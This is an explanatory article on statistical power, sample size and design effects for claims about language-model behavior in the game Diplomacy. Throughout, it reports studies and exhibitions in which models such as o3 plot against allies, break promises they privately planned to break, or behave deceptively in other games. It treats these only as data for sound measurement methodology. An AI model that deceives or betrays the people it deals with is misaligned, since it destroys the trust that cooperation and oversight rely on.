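# Statistical power and the number of games needed for claims about language-model behavior in Diplomacy

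## The game, the claims made from it and the meaning of statistical power

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer created it in 1954 and published it in 1959. Players spend much of their time talking to each other, forming alliances and making promises that they may keep or break. Researchers now have language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play Diplomacy, and use the games to claim that one model betrays more than another, keeps its alliances better or wins more often.

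Such claims compare rates, and a rate from a handful of games can differ greatly from the rate over thousands. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. It depends heavily on how much data the study collects, and in Diplomacy it is hard to say how much data one game provides.

### The rules that matter

The official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), lists seven Great Powers, or "countries" for short: England, Germany, Russia, Turkey, Italy, France and Austria. "Country" is the safer word here because "power" also has a statistical meaning. The board has 34 supply centers, provinces that each allow their owner to keep one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centers, every other country starts with three, and the remaining twelve start unowned. The first country to control 18 centers,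 a majority, wins. The survivors can also agree to share a draw, or the players can set a turn limit in advance, and whoever holds the most centers at the end wins.

Each game year has two turns, Spring and Fall, and each turn opens with negotiation. Players may say anything to anyone, openly or in private, and nothing they say is binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units. All orders are revealed at once, so no player can check whether a partner is keeping a bargain before committing their own orders.

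Promises matter in Diplomacy because of how combat works. All units have the same strength and only one can occupy a province, so an army that attacks another alone fails. The attacker needs support from a second unit, which often belongs to another player. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) describe the game as zero-sum but say that players must still build coalitions. In the rulebook's example of a blocked move, Russia falsely tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay, so two German units that needed the space cannot move.

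According to the rulebook, the only element of chance in Diplomacy is the draw that assigns players their countries at the start.

### How a language model plays

A language model can't see a board, so it needs software, called a harness, that turns the board into text, passes messages between players and converts the model's output into orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harness that lets ordinary models play without special training. For each unit, the text lists the neighboring provinces, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centers still to take. The models then write messages to single players or to everyone. Next, each model writes a private summary of what it agreed to and whether it intends to comply, and rates every other country on a scale from enemy to ally. Finally, it gets a list of possible moves and writes its orders.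 If a reply is late or malformed, the harness prompts the model again, and if that fails, it orders the unit to hold, meaning to stay where it is.

This is full-press Diplomacy, the version with free negotiation by message. In the no-press version players send no messages at all.

Some of these implementation details affect what counts as a "betrayal". According to the harness's instructions, each model writes its orders without seeing the full negotiation log, so it may break a promise that the summary left out without intending to betray anyone. A default hold can likewise break a promise of support. The record of orders does not distinguish these cases from deliberate betrayal.

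### Promises, games and pairs

The claims that attract attention are usually about a model's character. *AI Diplomacy*, a project that the online publication Every launched in June 2025 with 18 models, described OpenAI's o3 as scheming and manipulating its rivals, and Anthropic's Claude as often preferring peace to victory. Read literally, those claims are about a disposition, meaning a tendency that persists across games, countries and opponents. Testing such a claim requires deciding what to count.

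One way to measure betrayal is to count broken promises. Duffy and colleagues used a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to pick out the promises in a model's messages and sort them into four types: defense, joint attack, neutrality and support. When it found several candidates at once, they kept the one with the highest confidence. A second GPT-4o judge compared each promise with the next set of orders and marked it kept or broken. The betrayal rate is the share of promises broken.

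Another way is to count games, asking whether the model won or whether it ever attacked an ally first. Each question has one yes-or-no answer per seat (one model playing one country in one game), however long the game lasts.

Alliances form between pairs of players, so they need a separate count. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) defines friendship between players for a set of 249 games between humans. Two players have an established friendship if they support each other's units in at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts that span at least three seasons, with no more than five seasons between consecutive acts. An alliance rate is the share of games in which two given players meet such a definition. The paper also defines betrayal between two players as an established friendship that ends in at least two hostile acts, such as invading the other's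 territory or supporting the other's enemy. The betrayer is the player who commits the first hostile act.

An imaginary game makes the difference concrete. Say it runs from Spring 1901 to Fall 1910, which is 20 turns, and the model under study plays France. Its promises in the first year might look like this:

| Turn | Promise by France | Order by France | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1901 | To England: keep the Brest fleet out of the English Channel | Brest fleet to the Mid-Atlantic | Kept |
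| Spring 1901 | To Italy: stay out of Piedmont | Marseilles army to Spain | Kept |
| Fall 1901 | To Germany: support the German army in the Ruhr into Belgium | Burgundy army to Munich | Broken |
| Fall 1901 | To England: stay out of the Channel again | Mid-Atlantic fleet to Portugal | Kept |

At two or three promises a turn, France has made about 50 by the end of 1910. If it broke 20 of them, its betrayal rate is 40%. Russia wins that fall by reaching 18 centers, so the game provides only one result for France, that it did not win. The seven players form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, only six of which include France. Perhaps four of the 21 pairs meet the test for an established friendship.

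One game has thus given 50 entries, one or 21, depending on the method of counting, and the methods classify the same events differently. The march on Munich is a broken promise and counts as much in the betrayal rate as a trivial lapse over the Channel would have. It isn't a betrayal on Niculae and colleagues' definition, since France and Germany had not been supporting each other for three seasons. A surprise attack on an old ally to whom France had promised nothing that turn could begin a betrayal on that definition, but the promise count would miss it. Two studies can therefore report different "betrayal" results for the same model without either having made a mistake.

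### Chance in a game without dice

Diplomacy has no dice, but sampling error still matters when language models play it. A language model normally picks its words by random sampling, so the same model in the same position can write a different message the next time, and so can the models in the other six seats. The game on record is one of many that might have happened. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, treats test questions similarly, as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool. The researcher wants to know the average over that pool.

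The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in sampling. For a proportion p from n independent observations, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If the 50 French promises were independent, the standard error of the 40% betrayal rate would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which here gives roughly 26% to 54%. Any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't, so the 95% describes the method. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of them would contain the true value.

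If a second model plays France in its own game and breaks 25 of 50 promises, the gap between the models is 10 points. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here 9.9 points, so the interval for the gap runs from about −9 to +29 points. These results are compatible with the second model being anything from somewhat more honest than the first to far more treacherous.

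A study like this can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a finding of a difference where none exists. By convention, researchers set their tests so that this happens 5% of the time when the true difference is zero. This does not mean that a given positive finding has a 5% chance of being wrong, a confusion that Greenland and colleagues single out. A false negative is a failure to detect a real difference. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size, which equals one minus the false-negative rate for that size. The usual target is 80%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, trace that figure to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false positive as about four times as serious as a false negative and offered the ratio as a reasonable default for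 behavioral research.

With 50 promises per model, the statistical power to detect a true gap between 40% and 50% is about 17% (own calculation, treating all promises as independent). Such a study would miss the difference about five times out of six. An observed gap must reach 19 points to clear the 1.96 threshold for significance, so any significant result in the right direction would show a gap at least nearly twice the real one. Naqvi and colleagues note more generally that a significant result from a study with low statistical power is more likely to be false and, if real, is likely to be exaggerated. That seems a serious worry for this literature, because striking stories about models spread fastest.

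Even studies with 80% statistical power can disagree. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies each have 80% power to detect a real effect, both will detect it 64% of the time, and only one will detect it 32% of the time. A reader might mistake the second outcome for a conflict between two labs' findings.

### The sample-size formula

For two proportions, and observations that are all independent, Naqvi and colleagues give a formula for the number needed in each group. With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% statistical power it becomes:

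n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the true rates of the two models. An estimated gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. If the true gap were exactly that size, chance would put the estimate below the threshold in half of all studies. With a true gap 0.84 standard errors larger, only 20% of studies would fall below it. A power of 80% therefore requires a true gap of 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

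For betrayal rates of 40% and 50%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 and the squared gap is 0.01. So n = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 384.2, which rounds up to 385 promises per model, or 770 in all. The last digit isn't meaningful, because the formula uses a normal approximation. Naqvi and colleagues' example, 50% against 65%, gives 167 per group, and an exact calculation gives a statistical power of 79.5% at that size.

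The number of promises needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two betrayal rates, so detecting small differences takes large samples. Distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 45% takes about 1,530 promises per model. The same formula can be solved for the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would detect with 80% probability. With 50 independent promises per model and one betrayal rate at 40%, the other would have to be about 67%. Naqvi and colleagues advise planning around the smallest difference that would matter in practice. There is no agreed figure for broken promises in a board game, so researchers have to choose one and explain why.

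The number of games needed to reach 385 observations per model depends on what counts as an observation. If every promise counts, eight games per model are enough, at 50 promises a game. If the claim is about something that either happens or doesn't in each game, such as attacking an ally first, each model needs 385 games. If all 21 pairs of players in a game count separately, each model needs 19.

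Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) illustrate this problem in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* with a hypothetical researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing one brain of each sex five times gives ten measurements, and so does weighing five brains of each sex once, but only the second set helps answer the question. In their account, the sample size is the number of units that the researcher assigns independently to the conditions, and those units must not influence one another. Measuring the same unit again doesn't increase the sample size.

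Diplomacy players constantly influence one another, so their decisions are not independent. France's 50 promises also come from one model, in one seat, with one set of neighbors, and what happened at Munich affects every later promise to Germany. The promises probably amount to more than one independent observation but fewer than 50, and statisticians correct for this with the design effect. Without an agreed definition of one independent observation in Diplomacy, the formula can return eight games or several hundred for much the same claim.

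## What a single showcase game can and cannot show

Two public claims about Anthropic's Claude models seem to conflict. Every's AI Diplomacy exhibition of June 2025 presented Claude as preferring peace to winning. In late September 2026, a chart circulated that supposedly showed Claude models lying and betraying more than any other family of models. This conflict does not establish that either claim is false or that Claude's character changed in the intervening fifteen months, because the models and games may have differed and a few games reveal little about a model.

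### Two claims about Claude

In the exhibition, every model could send up to five messages before each set of orders. Every (2025) wrote in a newsletter that the team ran "dozens of games", lasting up to 36 hours each, and then described the best moments. As Italy, o3 told Germany (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) that they were allies while plotting its downfall, and it told different players different lies for more than 40 game years. It also led a coalition to stop Germany from winning, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then won. The Claude models kept seeking peace even when this meant certain defeat. In their launch post on Product Hunt, a website for announcing new products, the makers made the stronger claim that Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". Neither the newsletter nor the launch post gives the number of games that each model played.

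The September 2026 chart is harder to assess because a search found no source for it. Its harness, number of games and error bars, if it had any, are unknown. Without them, nobody can tell whether the gap between Claude and the other families was larger than chance would produce.

*Four Bridges* (2026) reports a result from about the same time but from a different game, in which one agent knows which room is deadly and the others do not. The share of runs in which the informed agent behaved deceptively ranged from 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra was 2% to 17%, and the lower bound for the top three models was 93%. These bounds imply about 50 runs per model (own calculation), and with that many runs, chance cannot plausibly explain so wide a gap. But the models did not rank by developer, since Claude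 models ranged from 59% to 100% and GPT models from 6% to 90%. The result makes it believable that some recent Claude models deceive a lot in some games, but it does not verify the chart.

The claims from 2025 and 2026 could both be true, because they probably concern different models. The exhibition used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, all older than the Claude models in *Four Bridges*. The games and harnesses may also have differed, which can matter a great deal. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three models play six repeated games in which agents announce an action and then act. Each model broke almost none of its commitments in some games and almost all of them in others. The paper concludes that deception "is not a fixed model trait".

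One of those games also shows that a count of broken promises alone can reveal little about character, because two models with similar counts behaved very differently. In the diner's dilemma, people who share a bill each choose a cheap or an expensive dish. Five copies of Llama, Meta's model, announced the expensive dish but chose the cheap one almost every round, and each earned a payoff of 3.00. The GPT agents also broke most of their commitments, but they settled on the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each.

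### Where chance comes from

Duffy and colleagues cite "the high variance of matches" as one reason Diplomacy had been so hard to study. Every wrote on the exhibition's rules page that "There is no luck in this game", which is true of combat but does not rule out variance between matches.

Some of that variance comes from the random assignment of countries, which determines a model's neighbors and gives it an extra starting unit if it plays Russia.

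More randomness comes from the models' own output. Setting a model's temperature to zero should make it pick its most likely next word every time, but this does not reliably remove the randomness. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), researchers had models predict how a Diplomacy board would change. At temperature zero, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol gave the same answer on every repetition in only 3 of 17 groups of repeated queries, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 2. Models that the researchers had trained for the task did so in all 17. Predicting a board is not the same as playing on it, but a model that gives varying predictions for one position will probably also send varying messages from it. Even if a model repeated itself perfectly, one game would not be enough to support a claim about its disposition, because the claim is meant to cover all the different games that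 small changes to the wording of a prompt could start.

Because all seven players' orders take effect simultaneously, the result of one player's move can also depend on what the others chose. Suppose that in Spring 1901 Germany orders its Munich army into Burgundy, a French province that borders two of France's three home centers, Paris and Marseilles. If France also sends an army there, both moves fail and little changes. If France has sent its armies elsewhere, the German army gets in. If Germany makes this move in 30% of games and France independently leaves Burgundy open in 40%, the invasion succeeds in 12% of games, even though neither model's tendencies change from one game to the next.

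The effects of an early accident like this one grow over the game. If the German army takes Paris that fall, Germany gains a center and can keep one more unit in 1902 than it otherwise could, while France can keep one fewer. Germany then has better odds of taking the next center. France also has new reasons to beg, lie or change sides, so the accident affects its record of keeping promises as well as its chance of winning. Anyone who watched only that game might describe the French model as desperate and untrustworthy. In most of the other 88% of games, France would have been under less pressure that year and perhaps would have seemed more trustworthy.

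### Why one game cannot isolate a disposition

Suppose that the number of promises a model breaks in a game is an average plus four departures from it:

broken promises = average + model + country + opponents + chance

A claim about disposition is a claim about the "model" term. In the newsletter's example, the model is o3, the country is Italy, and the opponents include Gemini 2.5 Pro as Germany. A high total could come from o3's tendency to deceive, Italy's position, a German player who believed everything it heard, or luck. With only one total, we can't separate these effects. The other six seats don't help, because each adds unknown effects from its own model, country and set of opponents.

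According to Every's newsletter, DeepSeek's R1 had "a habit of changing personality based on which country it played". If that is right, a viewer who watched one game saw only how R1 behaves as one country, and R1 might never have made the threat that made it famous ("Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight") if it had played England. Only repeated games, with the models rotating through the countries and facing varied opponents, can separate the effect of the model from the effects of its country and opponents.

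A single game also gives no estimate of how much games differ. To estimate that spread, researchers square each game's distance from the average, add up the squares and divide by the number of games minus one. With one game, both the sum and the divisor are zero, so the result is undefined. The standard error of 7 percentage points calculated in the previous section from France's 50 promises in one game assumes independent promises and leaves out differences between games. If a model breaks 20% of its promises in half of its games and 60% in the other half, depending on how the opening goes, its long-run rate is 40%. A study of one game would most likely report an interval around either 20% or 60%, and with 50 promises either interval would usually miss the true rate.

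### What zero betrayals and one win are worth

The launch post's claim about Claude 4 Opus is a claim about zero events, and statisticians have an exact way to handle those. Suppose a model betrays an ally in a share p of its games, and the games are independent. The probability of seeing no betrayal in G games is (1 − p)^G. A value of p is hard to believe if it makes that probability smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^G equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains compatible with the record, called the one-sided 95% upper bound:

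upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/G)

| Games without a betrayal | Upper bound on the betrayal rate per game |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

After one peaceful game, the model might still betray an ally in 19 games out of 20. Even after twenty peaceful games in a row, it might do so in about one game in seven.

The table has a row for nine games because that is a reasonable guess at how many each model played in the exhibition. If "dozens" of games means 24, the minimum, and the 18 models shared the 168 seats equally, each played about nine. So even if Claude 4 Opus never betrayed anyone in the exhibition, it could still be a model that betrays an ally in more than a quarter of its games (own calculation). With 36 games and 14 seats per model, the upper bound on its betrayal rate falls only to 19%.

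A single game without betrayal can be better evidence than the table suggests if it gave the model many independent opportunities to betray. If a model made 50 promises and kept them all, and each was an independent test, the upper bound on its rate of broken promises would be about 6%. But a model that spends the whole game next to one reliable partner may face one real temptation or none, and most of its 50 promises then add very little evidence.

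A single win is also weak evidence that a model is better than average. If seven players are evenly matched and every game has exactly one winner, each player wins 1/7 of its games on average. Suppose a model that is twice as good wins 2/7. One win then favors "this model is twice as good" over "this model is average" by only 2 to 1, so a reader who began with even odds should now give the claim a probability of 67%. One win can't favor any hypothesis over "average" by more than 7 to 1, which is the ratio for a model that wins every game.

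A strong model loses 5/7 of its games and an average one 6/7, so each loss lowers the odds that a model is strong, multiplying them by 5/6. After one win and three losses, the evidence favors the strong model by only 2 × (5/6)³, or about 1.2 to 1, even though the observed win rate of 25% is much closer to 2/7 than to 1/7. o3's last-minute victory over Germany is therefore weak evidence of skill.

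### Why selected highlights prove little

People rarely see a random game. They see the one that somebody thought worth showing, and that choice changes what the game can prove.

Suppose a dramatic betrayal occurs by chance in 5% of seats, whichever model is playing. Nobody has measured this rate, and treating the seats as independent is a simplification, but the result doesn't depend much on these details. The probability that a seven-seat game contains at least one such betrayal is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. In 24 games, with 168 seats, it is 99.98%, and the expected number is about eight. An editor who searches a few dozen games for a dramatic betrayal can therefore expect to find several, even if the models don't differ.

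Under the same assumptions, identical models can appear to have different characters. If 18 identical models play nine seats each, the probability that a given model commits at least one dramatic betrayal is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. About seven of the 18 would therefore have a betrayal on record, typically including one model with two, and the other eleven would have none (own calculation). A writer who compared the logs could describe a few models as cunning manipulators and a larger group as loyal, and support each description with real quotations, even though the differences were entirely due to chance.

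The selection also happens more than once. The team chose moments for the newsletter, where Every also pointed readers to a video about one of the games, and journalists then chose from that selection. Xataka On, a technology news site, reported that the competition "revealed the algorithmic personalities" of the models, describing o3 as Machiavellian and Claude 4 Opus as a "self-destructive pacifist". These descriptions turn a pattern in some games into a fixed trait. The same article called the exhibition a Rorschach test that exposed "our projections", which seems more accurate.

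The portraits of o3 as a schemer and Claude 4 Opus as unusually loyal may be accurate, but the highlights would look much the same whether o3 schemed in most of its games, half of them, or one in ten. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how many seats o3 played and in how many of them it schemed, by a definition fixed before anyone read the logs.

### What one game can establish

A single game can still prove that a behavior is possible, and sometimes that is enough. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes an example from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, Meta's agent for full-press Diplomacy. Zijlstra played Austria in a no-press game against Diplodocus, another Meta system, which had Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home center, which no-press players would often take as an act of war. Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position.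 Zijlstra describes the approach as one that "humans get trained out of" as they gain experience. The game showed that the approach could work, but one game can't show whether it works more often than the conventional opening, because that requires comparing success rates.

A single example can also refute a claim that a model never does something. If Claude 4 Opus attacks one trusting ally in one properly recorded game, "it never betrays anyone" is false, however many peaceful games came before. Peaceful games can only lower the upper bound on its betrayal rate. The exhibition's story about o3 is therefore better supported than its story about Claude, as long as readers take the o3 story to mean that o3 can keep up an elaborate deception. A company considering letting a model negotiate on its behalf might reasonably care about that ability without knowing how often the model uses it.

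The proof depends on the quality of the record, though, because a harness fault can look like a deliberate betrayal. The best evidence of intent is a statement the model wrote before acting. To capture this, Shi and colleagues designed their games with separate stages for private intent, public announcement and final action. In the conditions where agents broke the most commitments, they had planned the break in private more than 90% of the time. The private summaries in Duffy and colleagues' harness can serve the same purpose. One game in which o3 promises support, privately notes that it will attack and then attacks is strong evidence that o3 can deceive on purpose.

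Single games are also a good source of hypotheses. For example, researchers could test the remark about R1's changing personality by having R1 play different countries against the same opponents. Duffy and colleagues replay key moments from a game, and repeated replays of one striking position can begin to build a proper sample.

Finally, one game can expose faults in the harness. The newsletter reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32b, as England, wrote 300-word messages and overthought "itself into early elimination". Another possible explanation is that the model was so wordy that it often answered late or in the wrong format, and the harness made its units hold by default while its neighbors advanced. The game's log would show how many of England's holds the model chose and how many were defaults. Such a fault would affect every other game QwQ-32b played with the same software, so it is worth finding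 before running a hundred more.

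## Why moves and promises within one game are not independent

Twenty games with 50 recorded promises each give 1,000 promises but fewer than 1,000 independent observations. The more closely the promises within a game resemble one another, the fewer independent observations there are.

### What makes a game's promises alike

Alliances and wars last for many turns. In the human games that Niculae and colleagues studied, a friendship two seasons old ended with probability 35%, and one between pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more ended with probability 23%. Wars were more persistent. A two-season conflict turned into friendship with probability 7%, and one of more than ten seasons with probability 5%. The exact figures may not carry over to language models, but if their wars are similarly persistent, France's promises to Germany in 1903 and 1904 will tend to be either both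 kept or both broken.

A betrayal can also change how the victim behaves for the rest of the game. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues built Diplomacy agents that agree on contracts about their next moves. After a broken contract, some of these agents refuse all further deals with the offender, and others choose moves that reduce the offender's chance of winning. The researchers programmed this retaliation into agents that are not language models, so the experiment is not evidence that Claude or GPT would retaliate, but it shows how retaliation can affect the data. Another agent, tuned to play against the retaliators, kept every contract until breaking one would gain it a lot and the others could do little in response. After that, it broke contracts whenever doing so seemed advantageous. It honored 99.8%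 of its contracts overall, and its breaches occurred in a few games, mostly late. A sample that missed those games would make the agent look perfectly honest, however many contracts the sample contained.

When a country pulls ahead, its relations with all the others change at once. In Duffy and colleagues' games, other players rated a model less favorably as its military grew, and the growing model's own ratings of them fell further, except when the model was Claude Opus 4. A leading France may therefore break promises to three neighbors in the same year for the same reason. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chan, 2026) describes 61 games of a seven-player variant set in ancient China, with Claude Opus 4.6 in every seat. In one set of games, the weakest state expanded further than usual but survived no more often, which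 Chan attributes to coalitions against it. This evidence is thin because it compares 3 survivals in 10 games with 4 in 11.

Duffy and colleagues' harness also puts recent entries from the model's private diary into each new prompt, along with its goals and its ratings of the other countries. A plan from one turn is then part of the input for the next, and can lead the model to break several promises. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, pressed Italy into concessions, noted in its diary that its army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy", and invaded although Italy had complied.

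Some links between promises make their outcomes less alike. If France promises the same army's support to both England and Germany, it must break at least one promise and will probably keep the other. The links that make outcomes more alike seem likely to be stronger, but this would need to be checked with data.

### From correlation to the design effect

The usual measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, in this case games. It is 0 when promises from the same game are no more alike than promises from different games, and 1 when the promises in each game are either all kept or all broken.

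For yes-or-no outcomes with an overall rate p, the total variance is p(1 − p), and the between-game variance is ρp(1 − p). With a betrayal rate of 40% and ρ = 0.1, the between-game variance is 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024. Its square root is 0.155, so a game's underlying betrayal rate would typically differ from 40% by about 15 percentage points. The model imagined in the previous section breaks 20% of its promises in half its games and 60% in the rest, so its between-game variance is 0.04 and its ρ is 0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 0.17.

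The effect on the standard error follows from the variance of a mean. Code each promise as 1 if broken and 0 if kept, and call the variance of one outcome σ². The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. A game with m promises has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ². Dividing the sum by m to get the game's betrayal rate divides the variance by m²:

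variance of a game's rate = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If promises were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Averaging over G independent games divides the expression by G and leaves the design effect unchanged. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives the same factor for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment.

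For 20 games with 50 promises each, a betrayal rate of 40% and ρ = 0.1, the calculation runs as follows (own calculation; the value of ρ is an assumption):

- The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9.
- The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent promises that would give the same precision, is 1,000 / 5.9, or about 170.
- The standard error grows from √(0.24/1,000) = 1.5 points to √(0.24/170) = 3.8 points.
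- The 95% margin grows from about ±3 points to ±7.4.

Longer games and models that send more messages provide more observations, but they can't raise the effective sample size above G/ρ, where G is the number of games and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same game. With m observations per game, the effective sample size is Gm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. This is always less than G/ρ because 1 + (m − 1)ρ is greater than mρ when ρ is between 0 and 1. For 20 games and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 200 independent observations.

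| Promises per game | Total promises in 20 games | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 105 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 169 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 183 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 198 |

Recording 1,000 promises per game instead of 50 adds 19,000 promises but increases the effective sample size by only 29. Spreading the original 1,000 promises over 40 games, at 25 each, would raise the effective sample size to 294. Naqvi and colleagues make the same point about education trials, where the number of classes or hospitals usually matters more than the number of learners in each.

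The formula simplifies by treating every pair of promises in a game as equally correlated. Two promises to Germany in 1903 are surely more strongly correlated than one to Germany in 1901 and one to Turkey in 1910. The formula still holds if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs, but that average depends on the length of the game. A value estimated from five-year games may be too high for twenty-year games.

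### What value ρ might take

No published estimate of ρ seems to exist for promises in Diplomacy, or for behavior within any other negotiation game between language models, so the 0.1 in the example is a placeholder.

The closest figures come from sessions in which AI agents work on software repositories. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports intraclass correlations within a repository of 0.155 for divergence, 0.082 for omission and 0.153 for repair. With 50 promises per game, values from 0.082 to 0.155 would give design effects between 5.0 and 8.6. Naqvi and colleagues put the typical range in health education at 0.01 to 0.10. Diplomacy players attack and retaliate against each other, unlike agents in separate repository sessions or students in a class, so a Diplomacy game could well have a higher ρ.

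ρ may differ between models. In Duffy and colleagues' data, Kimi-K2's betrayal rate varied little from game to game, while the rates of the three other models they tracked varied more. If ρ is lower for Kimi-K2, the same number of games gives a more precise estimate of its betrayal rate than of the others'.

A published intraclass correlation may measure something other than correlation within a game. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) reports values of 0.93 and 0.98 for a bluffing game, but these measure how closely the models' win rates agreed when the researchers repeated the same 598 matches. Only 62% of the matches had the same winner in all three runs. Anyone who used 0.93 to calculate the design effect would wrongly conclude that 1,000 promises carry only as much information as about 21 independent ones.

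### Estimating ρ from a pilot

A small pilot study can provide an estimate. Suppose a model plays ten games, makes 50 promises in each and breaks 6, 10, 14, 17, 20, 21, 23, 26, 29 and 34 of them. It has broken 200 of 500 promises, or 40%. The steps are:

1. Compute each game's betrayal rate (12%, 20%, 28% and so on) and the variance of the ten rates, dividing by nine. This gives 0.0295.
2. Compute the variance within each game, which is the game's rate times one minus the rate, times 50/49 to correct for the finite number of promises. The average over the ten games is 0.218.
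3. Subtract the spread that chance alone would produce between games, 0.218 / 50 = 0.0044. The remaining between-game variance is 0.0252.
4. Divide by the total: 0.0252 / (0.0252 + 0.218) = 0.10.

This is the one-way analysis-of-variance estimate. Step 3 can produce a negative number when the rates happen to be close. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials* uses the same method for yes-or-no outcomes among newborns and sets negative estimates to zero. With ten games, a zero obtained that way is weak evidence that the promises are independent.

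The estimate of 0.10 is very uncertain. A 95% interval based on the F distribution is about 0.04 to 0.30 (own calculation, assuming the game rates are roughly normally distributed). The design effect could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 16, and 1,000 promises in 20 games could be equivalent to as few as 63 independent ones or as many as 330. More promises per game would hardly narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from basing the estimate on only ten games. With 30 games and the same estimate, the interval would be about 0.06 to 0.18.

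Rutterford and colleagues describe several ways to plan under this uncertainty. Researchers can assume a deliberately high ρ, which is safe but may waste money, or average the statistical power over a range of plausible values. They can also re-estimate ρ partway through the study and adjust its size, although Rutterford and colleagues caution that nobody knows how early such an estimate becomes stable. For Diplomacy, assuming a high ρ seems the sensible default until someone publishes a measured value.

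### Analyzing the games once they are over

A finished study can use the differences between its own games instead of guessing ρ. Four methods do this, and the ten-game pilot shows how they compare.

The simplest method reduces each game to one number, its betrayal rate, and treats the ten rates as the observations. Their standard deviation is 17.2 points, so the standard error is 17.2 / √10 = 5.4 points. With so few games, the multiplier for the margin of error should come from the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation. For ten games it is 2.26 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of ±12.3 points. To compare two models that played in separate games, a researcher runs a t-test on the two sets of rates. Rutterford and colleagues note that this test remains fairly reliable with few clusters. The test can't adjust for features of a single promise, such as whether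 it offered support or neutrality.

Related studies already account for this kind of dependence. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) uses 1,644 model calls but bases its inference on paired games, not individual calls. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) averages repeated trials within each task before computing variances, because pooling the trials would violate the assumption of independence.

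**Cluster-robust standard errors.** This method keeps all 500 promises in the analysis but lets those from one game be correlated in any way. With N promises in total, x for the outcome of one promise and x̄ for the overall rate, the formula is:

SE = (1/N) × √[ Σ over games ( Σ over promises in the game (x − x̄) )² ]

The inner sum is how many more promises the model broke in that game than the overall rate predicts. In the pilot, that rate predicts 20 broken promises per game, so the ten sums are −14, −10, −6, −3, 0, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 14. Their squares add up to 664, and √664 / 500 gives a standard error of 5.2 points. This is slightly too small because x̄ comes from the same ten games, and multiplying by √(10/9) corrects it to 5.4, the same as for the game means. The two methods give identical results when all games have the same number of promises. When games have different numbers of promises,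 the robust formula still works, but it becomes unreliable if one or two very long games contain most of them.

Miller recommended clustered standard errors for any language-model test whose questions come in related groups, and advised researchers to report the number of groups alongside the number of questions. The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On results from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. This is a design effect of 9.3, so the questions give only about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which repeats 250 math problems in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

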